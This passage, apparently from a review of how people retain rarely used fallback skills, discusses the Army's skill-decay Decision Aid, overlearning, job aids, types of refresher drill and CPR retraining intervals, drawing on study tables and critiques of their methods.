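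For a civilian example, suppose staff must start a standby generator by hand when the automatic start fails. They have no written instructions (0 points). The task has eight steps (12), and only some of them must follow a set order (0). At a few steps, staff can check for themselves that they are doing it correctly (11). The time limit is fairly easy to meet (35) and the thinking is simple (28). Staff must remember five settings (13), which are somewhat hard to remember (12), and the task needs little hand skill (0). The total is 111, so the rule predicts that 31% of staff could start the generator after eight weeks, 10% after 16 and 3% after 24.

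Rose and colleagues tell raters to score a task as soldiers would be tested on it, even if the real operation would differ. A generous time limit in the test therefore raises the predicted retention, although a real failure may allow much less time. For a fallback skill, both the rating and the test should use the time that a real failure would allow.

### How well the scores predicted performance

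The team compared its predictions with what the artillery soldiers could actually do. These are six of the 22 tasks.

| Task | Predicted to pass, first test | Passed after two months | Predicted to pass, second test | Passed after five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the powder charge | 94% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Dismantling the M60 machine gun | 84% | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| Setting up the collimator | 65% | 95% | 42% | 49% |
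| Choosing ammunition | 61% | 63% | 37% | 9% |
| Measuring the barrel's angle | 54% | 48% | 29% | 64% |
| Lining up the telescope with the barrel | 32% | 20% | 10% | 21% |

The correlation between the predicted and actual pass rates was 0.91 after two months, 0.61 after five and 0.71 after seven. Across all 22 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of about 9 percentage points at the first test and 19 at the second. The method therefore ranked tasks well from easy to hard, but its predicted percentages were unreliable beyond two months.

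Practice between tests explains some of the error, because the predictions assume that soldiers don't practise. About half the soldiers said they had received individual training on the tasks before the first test, and about 70% reported some between the first and second tests. By the third test, average performance had risen to 79%, compared with a predicted 41%. The second and third sets of predictions also match what the rule gives for 16 and 24 weeks, although the researchers tested the soldiers after five and seven months. Predictions for the actual gaps would have been lower and, on average, further from the results.

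The artillery comparison may not be a true test, although Rose and colleagues call it one because the artillery results did not go into the scoring. By their own account, they derived the points from pass rates on 54 other tasks two months after training, but chose the rule for longer gaps partly because it fitted the artillery results. They also added the time-limit question after finding that their predictions for timed artillery tasks were too high, and they recalculated the points with the artillery tasks included. A fair test would need new tasks and soldiers who had not practised.

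The method is still useful for deciding which task to test first, because that decision depends on the ranking. A manager should not use its percentages to set a yearly or half-yearly interval. The method also assumes that everyone can do the task at the start, so it cannot detect a course that leaves some people untrained.

### Which people forget faster

The Decision Aid predicts how a group will do, but according to its manual, it cannot predict the performance of any one soldier. The Army had a chance to study differences between people in 1991, when it called up about 20,000 members of the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of trained former soldiers, for the Gulf War. A year earlier, *Individual Ready Reserve*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, had found that the Army was not following a directive to determine how much skill these reservists lost and when they needed refresher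 training.

Steinberg (1991), in *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up*, surveyed 3,051 of the recalled soldiers. About 8% had been in the reserve pool for less than three months, 78% for three to 12 months and 14% for more than a year, so findings about this group mostly concern gaps of under a year.

Wisher led a companion study of how much skill the reservists had lost. His team reported that skill and knowledge both followed the usual pattern, with most of the loss early in the period without use. Soldiers' scores on the Army's general aptitude test and its tests of job skills predicted who was more susceptible to decay.

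In 1993, Wisher and his colleagues followed this up with 99 combat engineers who had volunteered for a mobilisation exercise and had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. The engineers took a knowledge test before and after five days of refresher training. They also took hands-on tests of 18 tasks, each straight after the training on that task.

The researchers compared people who had been away for up to two years, for two to four years and for longer. They found no consistent differences in knowledge before the training, gains from it or hands-on scores. But everyone had been away for at least seven months, so if most forgetting happens early, they may already have lost most of what they were going to lose. The hands-on tests also measured relearning, not just what people had retained.

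Background mattered much more. After the five days, 75% of engineers who had served a full tour of duty reached the standard on the knowledge test, compared with 53% of those who had only completed their initial training. Among engineers at or above the 50th percentile on the aptitude test, 93% reached the standard, compared with 47% of those below it. In the hands-on tests, aptitude made a difference only among engineers with initial training alone. In that group, the higher scorers did 90% of the tasks without an error or a prompt, and the lower scorers did 75%. Wisher and colleagues concluded that the Army should stop choosing whom to recall based only on time away, and also consider prior service and aptitude.

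Aptitude had much less effect in the artillery study. Scores on the artillery section of the Army's entrance tests were not strongly related to accuracy, although higher scorers were reliably faster on six of the 14 timed tasks at the first test. The kinds of test used may explain some of the contrast, since a general aptitude test is more likely to predict scores on a written knowledge test than skill at handling a breech. The artillery soldiers had also practised every task until they performed it correctly a few months before, while many of the engineers were relearning tasks after years away. The finding about prior service is more useful to a civilian employer. Staff who did a job by hand for years before it was automated will probably regain the skill faster than colleagues who learned it only on a course, so the same refresher course may be too short for some people and longer than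 others need.

### When a checklist can replace practice

A good job aid lets people read some steps instead of remembering them. The first experiment in the Army project tested vehicle mechanics on six tasks with their technical manuals open. Two months after training, they averaged less than one error per task, but they had no time limits and took substantially longer than before. The researchers concluded that the mechanics took their time and did the work correctly, mainly because they had the manuals.

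Only some documents work this well. In the manual, an excellent aid is easy to read, covers every step and shows which tools to use, how to use them and which safety steps to watch for, often with pictures. A technical reference book counts as poor because it explains general principles and the user has to work out the procedure. The table applies the Decision Aid's rule to different versions of the generator task. The last column shows how long the predicted share of people who can do the task takes to fall to 80%.

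| Version of the task | Score | After 8 weeks | After 16 weeks | After 24 weeks | Weeks until 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 111 | 31% | 10% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Very good card, leaving a few simple facts to remember | 161 | 81% | 66% | 53% | 8.5 |
| Excellent card on the machine | 174 | 94% | 88% | 83% | 29 |
| Excellent card, but a time limit that is difficult to meet | 139 | 59% | 35% | 21% | 3.4 |
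| Excellent card, but very complex thinking | 146 | 66% | 44% | 29% | 4.3 |

Under this rule, a good card helps more than any realistic amount of drilling, but the size of the benefit is partly guesswork. When the researchers first worked out the points, 49 of their 54 tasks involved no job aid and none had an excellent one, so they gave an excellent aid the same number of points as the best possible answers to the three questions it replaces. No task involved very complex thinking either, so the points for that answer were also a judgement. The mechanics' results make it credible that a good card helps, but a department should test its own card with staff who have not practised.

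A tight time limit removes much of the benefit of written instructions. People can follow a card for a generator that has to start within half an hour, but someone managing a blocked airway has no time to find the right line. The mechanics' results fit this, since the manuals preserved their accuracy but did nothing to stop them slowing down.

Job aids also help less when the hard part is deciding what is wrong. In the manual, Rose and colleagues note that aids are generally less useful for complex thinking than for rote memory or set procedures. A card for each fault helps only once someone has identified the fault. Even a simple chart leaves some thinking to the user. In one artillery task, soldiers had to find the right aiming mark from a chart attached to the howitzer. The chart listed distances of 1,000 and 1,200 metres, but the researchers gave them a target at 1,100. Some forgot to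 look at the chart and others chose the wrong mark, and after two months only about a third passed.

People may also be unable to reach or use the aid. Instructions stored on the computer system that has failed are useless, so staff need a paper copy in a place they know. Using the document takes practice too. One of the 22 artillery tasks was to open the technical manual at the section on breech maintenance. Only 21% of soldiers did so before training, compared with 88% two months after training and 72% five months after. The researchers noticed that soldiers could hardly prop the manual open to read it while both hands were on the heavy breech. A drill for a task that depends on a checklist should therefore start with staff fetching the document and following it with their hands full.

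## Deciding how much to train at the start and what each drill contains

A manager who knows which steps people forget can add practice to the original course or hold drills later. Both choices involve some guesswork, because most research on extra initial practice covers gaps of a few weeks, and the closest comparison of drill methods used students who had only just learned a simulated task.

### When to stop the first course

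Many courses end the first time a trainee gets the task right. Overlearning is practice beyond that point, measured as a percentage of the practice it took to get there. Someone who needs four attempts to get a task right and then does four more has had 100% overlearning.

A single correct run can be luck. If a trainee has a probability q of getting the whole task right on any attempt, and is not improving, the chance of at least one correct run in k attempts is

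$$P = 1-(1-q)^k$$

A trainee who gets the task right half the time (q = 0.5) has a 94% chance of at least one correct run in four attempts. A course that stops at the first correct run will therefore pass nearly all such trainees. Three correct runs in a row are much harder to get by luck, since the same trainee has a one-in-eight chance of getting them in the first three attempts.

*Effect of Overlearning on Retention* (Driskell, Willis and Copper, 1992) pooled experiments on people who kept practising after they had learned a task. The overall benefit was moderate, and it depended on the amount of extra practice, the type of task and the length of the gap before the test. For cognitive tasks the effect size (d) was 0.75, which puts the average person who kept practising ahead of about 77% of those who stopped. The education writer Didau reports their estimate that the benefit halves after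 about 19 days.

*The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) points out that the 0.75 average comes from 11 studies, nine of which tested people only within a week. None waited more than four weeks. Two of the 11 put the extra practice on a later day, which raised the average because people usually remember longer when they practise on separate days.

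Rohrer's team then ran two experiments with longer gaps. In the first, 130 students learned which country each of ten towns was in. Half went through the list 5 times and half 20 times, each time writing their answers and then seeing the correct ones. After one week, the students with more practice remembered 70% of the pairs and the others 31%. After nine weeks, the figures were 24% and 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the one-week advantage was probably larger than overlearning alone would produce, because most of the students with less practice stopped before they had got through the list once without a mistake, which is when overlearning begins.

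In the second experiment, 88 students had the same total time to learn the meanings of either 10 or 20 rare words. Those with 10 words did better after a week, by 64% to 38%, but after four weeks the gap had narrowed to 22% against 18%. The students with the longer list remembered more words in total at both tests, so for vocabulary, extra study time is better spent on new words. A fallback procedure is different because remembering only half of it is useless, and Rohrer's team accept that overlearning may be sensible where forgetting has dire consequences.

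Overlearning may help even less when the skill is a method of calculation. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practice on the Retention of Mathematics*, students solved either three or nine practice problems of one kind in a single session. The six extra problems made no difference to test scores one or four weeks later.

Older experiments with physical tasks are more encouraging. Gawron describes a 1971 study of 80 students who learned to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, those with 200% overlearning had kept more of the skill than those with none. In the experiment on simulated space missions, people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much as those who had practised 120 times. But the advantage does not last indefinitely. In a 1958 experiment on a tracking task, people who had practised for eight hours were no better after two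 years than those who had practised for one hour.

### Extra practice now or a refresher later

Schendel and Hagman (1980), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, compared the two options directly. They taught army reservists to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun, which they scored on 35 steps. Thirty-eight reservists finished the experiment, and 21 of them had some earlier training on the gun.

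Soldiers in one group stopped after their first run without an error. Those in a second group immediately did as many extra runs as they had needed to get there, so a soldier who had needed two runs did two more. A third group did the same number of extra runs four weeks later. All three groups came back eight weeks after the first session and had no demonstration or warm-up, so their first run that day was a fair cold test.

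| | Stopped at first correct run | Extra runs at once | Extra runs after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the analysis | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Length of first session | About 30 minutes | 45 to 50 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Further sessions before the final test | None | None | One |
| Errors on the first run at four weeks | No test | No test | 5.25 |
| Errors on the first run at eight weeks | 6.21 | 2.20 | 2.67 |
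| Runs needed to get it right again | 2.43 | 1.90 | 1.58 |

Extra practice cut errors at eight weeks by more than half, whether soldiers did it immediately or four weeks later. The immediate extra runs took 15 to 20 minutes and saved about half a run of relearning, or only a minute or two, since a correct run took these soldiers about three minutes. The extra time is therefore worthwhile for a task that people must get nearly right on the first attempt, but not if they will have time to relearn it. The later runs took about as much practice and also required bringing soldiers and guns together on another day.

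The soldiers who kept training after their first correct run could already do the task reliably. Only two of them made an error during the extra runs, and each made one. Even so, their average time fell from 190 seconds to 152, and two months later they remembered far more than the soldiers who had stopped at their first correct run.

The comparison between the two kinds of extra practice is less clear, because one group had last handled the gun eight weeks before the final test and the other only four. Schendel and Hagman acknowledge this, but argue that soldiers did all their forgetting in the first four weeks, because errors at four weeks (5.25) were not reliably lower than at eight (6.21). Those figures come from different soldiers, in groups of 12 and 14, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. If forgetting did continue, the soldiers who did their extra practice straight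 away had twice as long to forget and still did as well as the others.

The refresher was also weaker than it needed to be. Soldiers did a set number of runs without a fresh demonstration, and by the end only five of the 12 had regained the standard of making no errors. A drill that continued until everyone met the standard would probably have done more for the other seven.

Schendel and Hagman suggest holding half as many refresher sessions and doubling the training in each. Their experiment supports longer training at the start, but it covered only one eight-week gap, not a repeating schedule. They exclude especially dangerous or tiring procedures from this advice, because long sessions of such work may spoil learning.

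Trainees cannot reliably say when they have had enough practice. Before the final test, the soldiers estimated how many runs they would need to get the task right again. The group average was almost exactly right, but individual soldiers' estimates were almost unrelated to their results (a correlation of 0.08). Instructors can be wrong too. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that instructors who never see trainees' later performance tend to assume that whatever produces high scores in training also produces lasting skill.

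### Training to a fixed standard

Some hospitals don't let trainees finish a course until they reach a set score, however long that takes. Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues studied this approach in *Long-Term Retention of Central Venous Catheter Insertion Skills After Simulation-Based Mastery Learning* (2010). In the study, 61 junior doctors used a simulator to practise putting a tube into a large central vein until they reached the pass mark. Over the following year, 49 of them returned for retests, and more than 80% of those still passed.

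That is a good result for a year, but it is uncertain because a fifth of the doctors did not come back and the others may have inserted catheters in patients between tests. Everyone had met the pass mark, yet more than one in ten later fell below it. If the first drill is several months away, the course should therefore set its pass mark above the level needed in a real failure.

For a procedure whose first attempt matters, the evidence best supports training people until they perform it correctly, then roughly doubling the number of runs. The machine-gun result suggests that this will preserve the skill for about two months. Beyond that, the evidence is too limited to rely on extra initial practice alone, so drills are also needed.

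### Doing, testing, rehearsing and reading

A drill can consist of doing the task several times, being tested on it once, rehearsing it without the equipment, or reading the instructions again. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared the first three. In the study, 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes. The students also had to check the level of one tank every 50 seconds.

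The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different version of the task. One had a fixed order of 13 steps. Another had a branch, so that students had to read a temperature and then choose the right steps. The third had two sequences that students had to run at the same time. The students trained for two hours in the first week, and a quarter of them had no refresher. The others had one of these sessions a week later, each lasting about half an hour:

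- **Practice:** students started the plant four times, with the manual available.
- **Skill test:** students started it once without the manual, after reading that a small town depended on them for its water.
- **Symbolic rehearsal:** students worked on a computer but did not run the plant. They put steps in order, filled in gaps, looked for errors in a written sequence and marked their own answers.

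Students took the final test in the third week, again without help. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes they made on their first attempt, and how much purified gas they produced. On their best run at the end of training, most groups had averaged between 330 and 490 litres.

| Refresher | Mistakes, fixed order | Mistakes, with a branch | Mistakes, two sequences | Litres, fixed order | Litres, with a branch | Litres, two sequences |
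|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% | 83 | 19 | 44 |

Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice was reliably better than a single test. Students who took a test made about as many mistakes as those who did symbolic rehearsal. But on the version with a branch, students who had only rehearsed produced almost nothing. They could presumably still recall some of the steps, but that did not help them choose and carry out the right ones in time.

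The refreshers protected only part of the skill. Even the practice groups produced just 28% to 68% of their best output from the end of training. These figures exaggerate the loss, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four runs with a single attempt without a warm-up. They did this for every group, so it does not explain the differences between refreshers.

The experiments cannot show that practice is a better method than testing, because the practice group did four runs and the test group did one. Four unaided tests might have worked as well as four runs with the manual. Frank and Kluge still conclude that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher, partly because it takes less time. However, they report that both sessions lasted about half an hour, and that students practised in groups of four but took the test alone with an experimenter. A trainer with 20 staff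 would therefore need about two and a half hours for practice and ten for tests.

There is good reason to expect testing to help, because retrieving something from memory strengthens it, which psychologists call the testing effect. *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) pooled studies that compared tests with restudying the same material. Frank and Kluge note that most research on the testing effect used words and facts, and that the results for complex skills are mixed. In their own data, a test was more useful when students had to remember which branch to follow, and practice was more useful when they had to divide their attention between two sequences. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be checked in a separate study.

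*Counteracting skill decay* (2014) reports two earlier experiments by the same researchers, each with 68 people and the same kind of plant start-up. Practising the start-up and demonstrating it in a test both preserved the skill, although people found the demonstration more mentally demanding. Symbolic rehearsal and a written test of the procedure preserved knowledge of the steps, but people still lost a moderate amount of the skill itself. An operator who has had only those refreshers could explain the start-up correctly but make mistakes carrying it out.

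Mental practice, in which people imagine doing the task without moving, has a similar pattern. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1994 meta-analysis which found that it helped with both physical and cognitive tasks, but significantly more with cognitive ones. It costs almost nothing and needs no equipment, so it suits practising a diagnosis or a decision, but it is a poor substitute for handling a stiff valve or a heavy breech.

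Frank and Kluge did not test rereading the manual on its own. Rereading can remind people of settings and facts, but it does not make them recall or operate anything, so it is probably the weakest of the four options for a hands-on skill. If there is only time for reading, staff should first write down the steps from memory and then check them against the manual, which is close to symbolic rehearsal.

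### Practising the whole task or part of it

In the early 1960s the psychologists James Naylor and George Briggs, with several colleagues, tested whether people need to rehearse a whole task to retain it. In one experiment that Gawron describes, 68 students practised a reaction-time task and then rehearsed all of it, only its timing, only its spatial pattern or nothing. Any rehearsal made their responses more accurate than none, and rehearsing the whole task was best.

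In two more experiments, the best kind of rehearsal depended on the task. On a task with a set procedure, rehearsing one part worked best, a simplified version second best and the whole task third. All three were better than no rehearsal. On a tracking task, rehearsing the whole task was better than rehearsing a part.

A likely reason is that a procedure consists of separate steps, so people can work on the ones they find hard. In tracking, each correction depends on the one before, and there is no obvious place to divide the task. Tasks that people must do at the same time are hard to split for the same reason. In Frank and Kluge's study, students who had practised the whole start-up did best when they had to run two sequences together, and they checked the tank more often than students who had only rehearsed the steps.

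The amount of original training mattered more than the form of the rehearsal. Rehearsing the whole task worked better for people with up to five days of training, while rehearsing part of it worked better after eight days. After ten days of training, rehearsal made no difference. A separate experiment with 126 students led to the same conclusion, that enough initial training can outweigh the benefit of rehearsal. This is another reason to give experienced staff shorter drills, if their cold tests confirm they still have the skill.

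Drills for a long procedure can combine complete runs with separate practice of the difficult steps. Suppose a procedure takes 20 minutes and contains one difficult step that takes a minute. Three complete runs take an hour and give three attempts at that step. Spending the same hour on one complete run, 20 minutes of the difficult step alone and a second complete run gives 22 attempts. The first complete run can double as a cold test, and the second shows whether people can still do the step in its normal place, when they also have to attend to the steps before it.

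### Simulators, tabletop exercises and the real equipment

Training equipment does not have to look or work exactly like the real thing for people to remember a sequence. In a 1969 study described by Gawron, 60 army trainees learned to operate a missile launch control panel on a fully working panel, one without electric power or a reproduction. All three groups forgot about the same amount and needed about the same retraining. In a 1974 experiment on landing a space vehicle after a four-month gap, people who had used a static form of rehearsal had no crash landings and no significant loss of skill.

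Practising with pencil and paper may be enough for some long sequences. A 1978 study taught people to run a paint line with 83 ordered steps and 24 numerical settings. One group practised as they would on the job, another drew the control actions and the system's responses on paper, and a third made the movements without seeing the controls. Gawron reports no significant effect of a 70-day gap.

Arthur and colleagues explain that cheap training equipment can work because how it looks may matter much less than whether people have to do on it what the real task requires. An unpowered panel is good enough for practising the order of the switches, but it cannot teach someone to judge from the sound of an engine that it is about to stall, because the panel doesn't make that sound.

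Real surroundings can change a task in ways that a simulator leaves out. *Cognitive Readiness* (Kluge, 2016), a presentation on control-room training, shows how different the same refinery pressure gauge looks at midday and at sunset. Cold, noise, gloves, a locked cabinet or a missing tool can also change the task. This fits Arthur and colleagues' finding, based on very few results, that losses were larger when people were retested in different conditions.

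Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested people on a simulated process-control task two weeks after training. Social stress did not reduce their output, but it made them worse at monitoring. A quiet individual drill would miss this problem, which matters if monitoring is what keeps the plant safe during a manual start-up.

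A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a failure without touching any equipment, is closest to symbolic rehearsal. It can preserve knowledge of the steps, and it gives staff practice in deciding which fault they have, which procedure applies and whom to call, but not in carrying out the steps quickly by hand. It may be enough for most staff when the failure is slow and the written instructions are good, such as when an office switches to paper forms for a day.

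Kluge distinguishes rare situations that staff can handle with a known procedure, such as starting up a plant, from ambiguous ones with a serious threat and little time, where they have to solve a problem. Staff should practise the known procedure repeatedly. For the ambiguous situations, the trainer should vary the fault, because repeating the same one every year teaches people to handle that particular fault. This fits a 1972 review, quoted by Gawron, which found that specific training was best for retaining a single task, but general training was better when people had more training and the task involved uncertainty.

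Team skills need practice in a team. Kluge recommends that operators first learn their own tasks and then practise together on a simulator of the full control room, with a briefing before and a debriefing after. Operators who still struggle with their own tasks have little attention left for coordinating with others, and a team exercise will mostly show that they need individual practice.

*What should I do now?* describes two short refreshers in the chemical industry, similarly divided into one for technical skill and one for teamwork. In the first, 24 trainee technicians practised responding to an emergency in virtual reality, and afterwards they made fewer errors and responded faster. In the second, 45 people took part in three game-like sessions on the job and then showed more of the team behaviours the sessions were meant to encourage. Both studies were small, and they don't show whether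 a solo virtual-reality drill would improve teamwork or a team game would improve technical skill.

Some fallbacks are only worth drilling on the real equipment with the people who would use it. These include physically demanding tasks, especially those that involve awkward access or the feel of a part locking into place, and tasks in which one person's work depends on another's. For example, a ward might have to send handwritten prescriptions to a pharmacy that normally receives them by computer. Participants in a tabletop exercise might assume that the pharmacy can read and process the prescriptions, while a drill with real forms would show how long this takes and where forms get lost.

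Drills also need to test the equipment. Staff may have practised perfectly on a simulator for three years while the real generator's battery has gone flat. The drill should therefore include at least one complete start of the actual machine, under a realistic time limit, even if staff do most of their practice on something cheaper.

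## Choosing the time between drills

The best evidence on how often to drill comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), because researchers have randomly assigned people to different practice intervals. In CPR, a rescuer pushes repeatedly on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, and may also push air into the lungs (ventilation). Most people who know CPR seldom use it and have to perform it without practising first, as with a fallback skill, though it is not strictly one because no software has taken the job over. Manikins with sensors can score every compression, so the results depend little on an examiner's judgement.

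### How soon certified people fall below the standard

Rescuers should press an adult's chest 50 to 60 millimetres deep, 100 to 120 times a minute, and let it rise fully each time. In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) tested first-year nursing students who held certificates in basic life support, at ten American schools. A manikin scored their compressions and ventilations from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 75. Average scores in the four groups of students ranged from 55 to 62 for compressions and from 16 to 23 for ventilations. A certificate shows only that someone met the standard on the day of the course, so some students may have lost the skill and others may never have had much of it.

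A 2015 trial by Braun and colleagues avoids that doubt, because all 42 trainee doctors in it practised simulated resuscitations until they reached the standard. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* (Gugelmin-Almeida, Tobase and colleagues, 2022), a review of retraining in CPR for children, includes the trial. Of the doctors retested after two months, 92% still met the standard, compared with 71% after four months and 56% after six. With about 14 people in each group the percentages are rough, but the decline was reliable. At this rate, a hospital that wants 80% of its staff to pass at any time would miss its target after about three months without retraining.

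The loss can begin sooner. *Knowledge and Skill Retention of In-Service versus Preservice Nursing Professionals* reports that nurses' skills had started to decline six weeks after a course in child CPR, although they were still better than before it. Pupils trained at school seem to lose less. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that the average rate of correct compressions was 63.1% straight after training and 59.7% two to four months later, a drop that could be due to chance. But the pupils were still well short of mastery straight after training, so they had less skill to lose.

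Compression rate fades faster than depth. In an observational study by Garcia-Jorda and colleagues, which Gugelmin-Almeida's team also reviewed, 194 hospital staff scored 97% for rate at the end of training and 66% one to three months later, while their score for depth fell only from 99% to 96%. Only 36% to 47% of the nursing students' compressions were at the right rate, though more than 95% were in the right place. A metronome could help with rate, as a job aid that nobody has to read.

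Learning a simpler version of the skill may also help. Police officers taught only compressions were more accurate three months later than officers taught compressions and ventilations, according to *Comparison of Long-Term Effects between Chest Compression-Only CPR Training and Conventional CPR*.

### Practising monthly, quarterly, half-yearly or yearly

Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year. At each session, people did two minutes of CPR with a coach and a display of their performance, and repeated it until it was excellent or they had tried three times. Excellent CPR met each of three targets (depth, rate and letting the chest rise) in at least 90% of compressions. The trial analysed 167 people, and Yeung, Djarv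 and colleagues (2020) give the numbers in each group in *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)*.

| Time between sessions | People tested at one year | People who gave excellent CPR | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| 3 months | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| 6 months | 47 | 10 | 21% |
| 12 months | 48 | 7 | 15% |

The monthly group did reliably better than each of the other three groups. The differences among those three are small enough to be chance, so the trial gives little reason to drill every three months rather than every six.

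The staff who practised monthly also had many more sessions by the end of the year, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a short gap from that of more practice. This matters little to a manager, because a monthly schedule always brings both. Dropout is a more serious problem, and it was highest in the monthly group. If that group had kept 47 people, like the others, and the 21 extra people had all failed, its pass rate would have been 32% instead of 58%. That assumption is extreme, but people who keep turning up every month are probably keener than those who stop, so the true advantage is likely to be smaller than the one in the table.

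An earlier trial of 87 people working in children's hospital care (Lin and colleagues, 2018) gave almost the same result. After a year, 54% of those who practised at least monthly gave excellent CPR (25 of 46), compared with 15% of those who had yearly training (6 of 41). Lin also co-authored the 2019 trial, so the two results come from overlapping teams.

Less frequent practice may be enough if the main concern is how quickly people start. Yeung and colleagues describe a 2015 trial by Sullivan's team in which nurses either had 15-minute sessions at work every two, three or six months or took only the standard course. The table shows their median times in a simulated cardiac arrest.

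| Practice | Seconds to first compression | Seconds to electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard course only | 33 | 157 |
| Every 6 months | 21 | 138 |
| Every 3 months | 14 | 115 |
| Every 2 months | 13 | 109 |

Drilling every three months instead of every six cut the time to the first compression by 7 seconds, and drilling every two months cut it by only 1 more. But in the 2019 trial, most of the gain came from practising monthly instead of quarterly. The results may differ because remembering to start takes less practice than keeping depth, rate and release accurate for two minutes.

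A single refresher gives mixed results. Nishiyama and colleagues (2015) taught members of the public CPR in 45 minutes and gave half of them a 15-minute refresher six months later. At one year, those who had the refresher averaged 69 correct compressions out of 182 attempted in two minutes, while the others averaged 36 correct. In a 2021 trial by Sand and colleagues, described by Gugelmin-Almeida's team, nurses retrained at two months showed no measurable benefit at eight months. Only about 17% passed, with or without retraining. *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention* (2026) reports a similar result for novice nurses. Those who had repeated sessions did better straight after training than those who had one, but there was no sign of an advantage six months later.

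These results suggest that refreshers have to continue. They may become more effective with repetition, although the evidence for this is modest. In *Nursing training and retraining on cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, 56 nursing staff took a second course nine months after the first. Their practical scores fell by 7.6% after the first course and by 5.3% after the second.

### Sessions a day, a week, a month or a quarter apart

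Learning a skill and keeping it may need different intervals. In the 2020 trial, Oermann and colleagues randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four training sessions held a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 completed all four. Each session began with a test of 60 compressions and 12 ventilations without feedback. Students then watched a video, practised with on-screen feedback and repeated the test. The main comparison used the opening tests, which are close to cold tests.

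| Time between sessions | Compressions, start of second session | Compressions, start of fourth session | Ventilations, start of second session | Ventilations, start of fourth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80.6 | 90.0 | 70.1 | 88.1 |
| 1 week | 80.3 | 87.8 | 62.3 | 85.1 |
| 1 month | 77.1 | 83.2 | 53.3 | 78.2 |
| 3 months | 68.5 | 80.6 | 43.6 | 68.1 |

By the fourth session, students who had practised daily were ahead of those who had practised quarterly on both skills. But the daily group took its fourth test one day after its third session, while the quarterly group had gone three months without practice. The scores therefore show how fast people learn on each schedule, not who would still be able to do CPR a year later.

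The scores at the second session can be read as a small retention study, because every group had trained once before and differed only in how long it had waited. Compared with a one-day wait, compression scores were only 3.5 points lower after one month and 12 points lower after three. Ventilation scores were 17 points lower after one month and 27 points lower after three. Anyone choosing one interval for both skills should therefore base it on ventilations.

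Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) followed the same students for another year in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*. They again assigned the students at random, this time to a refresher every three months, every six months or on dates that a computer model chose for each person. Of the original 475 students, 336 took the first follow-up test and 225 finished the year. Most of the others had graduated and moved away.

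The students who had trained daily or weekly soon lost their lead. After three or six months, their compression scores had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations and their ventilation scores by about 0.8. Students who had trained monthly or quarterly did not get worse, partly because their starting scores already included the forgetting that happens over such gaps. At that first follow-up, students with shorter and longer gaps between sessions did not reliably differ. The article's abstract reports an advantage for the longer gaps, but the detailed results do not support it.

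After a year, the original spacing still made no difference, but the refresher interval did. Students who practised every three months scored higher than those who practised every six, on both compressions (d = 0.36) and ventilations (d = 0.53). Average compression scores were above the pass mark in every group.

Holding sessions close together has a practical advantage, even though it did not make the skill last longer. Students who trained daily finished their fourth session within days, and a year after that session they did no worse than students who had taken nine months to complete four. The quarterly students' average ventilation score was below the pass mark at the start of every session. Oermann and colleagues suggest starting with sessions a few days apart and then moving to refreshers months apart. This suits a fallback skill because staff may need it soon after the course.

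### A trial that found no difference between three and six months

Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, randomly assigned medical students in São Paulo to practise every three or six months. Of the 62 students who agreed to take part, 43 took the test at six months (23 in the three-month group and 20 in the six-month group). Both groups had a median score of 98%, and the researchers suggest that practising every six months may be enough.

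The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Two groups of n₁ and n₂ people have an 80% chance of showing a true difference, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, if the difference in standard deviations is at least about

$$d_{\min} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

With groups of 23 and 20 people, the smallest standardised difference a trial can reliably detect is 0.86. In the American follow-up, the difference in compression scores between three-month and six-month refreshers was 0.36, which a trial the size of the Brazilian one would detect only about one time in five. Detecting the gap between the 26% and 21% pass rates in the 2019 trial would take about 1,200 people in each group. Silva and colleagues planned their trial to detect only a large effect, so a null result does not rule out differences that would matter to a hospital.

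A bigger trial with the same scoring might not have found a difference either. Each student's score was the best of up to three attempts, and students could watch the simulator's feedback as they worked. On the first day, the same students scored a median of 60% without feedback and 95% with it. By six months, nearly everyone in both groups was close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. The students had also performed CPR on real patients a median of 2.5 times in the previous six months, so they were in practice.

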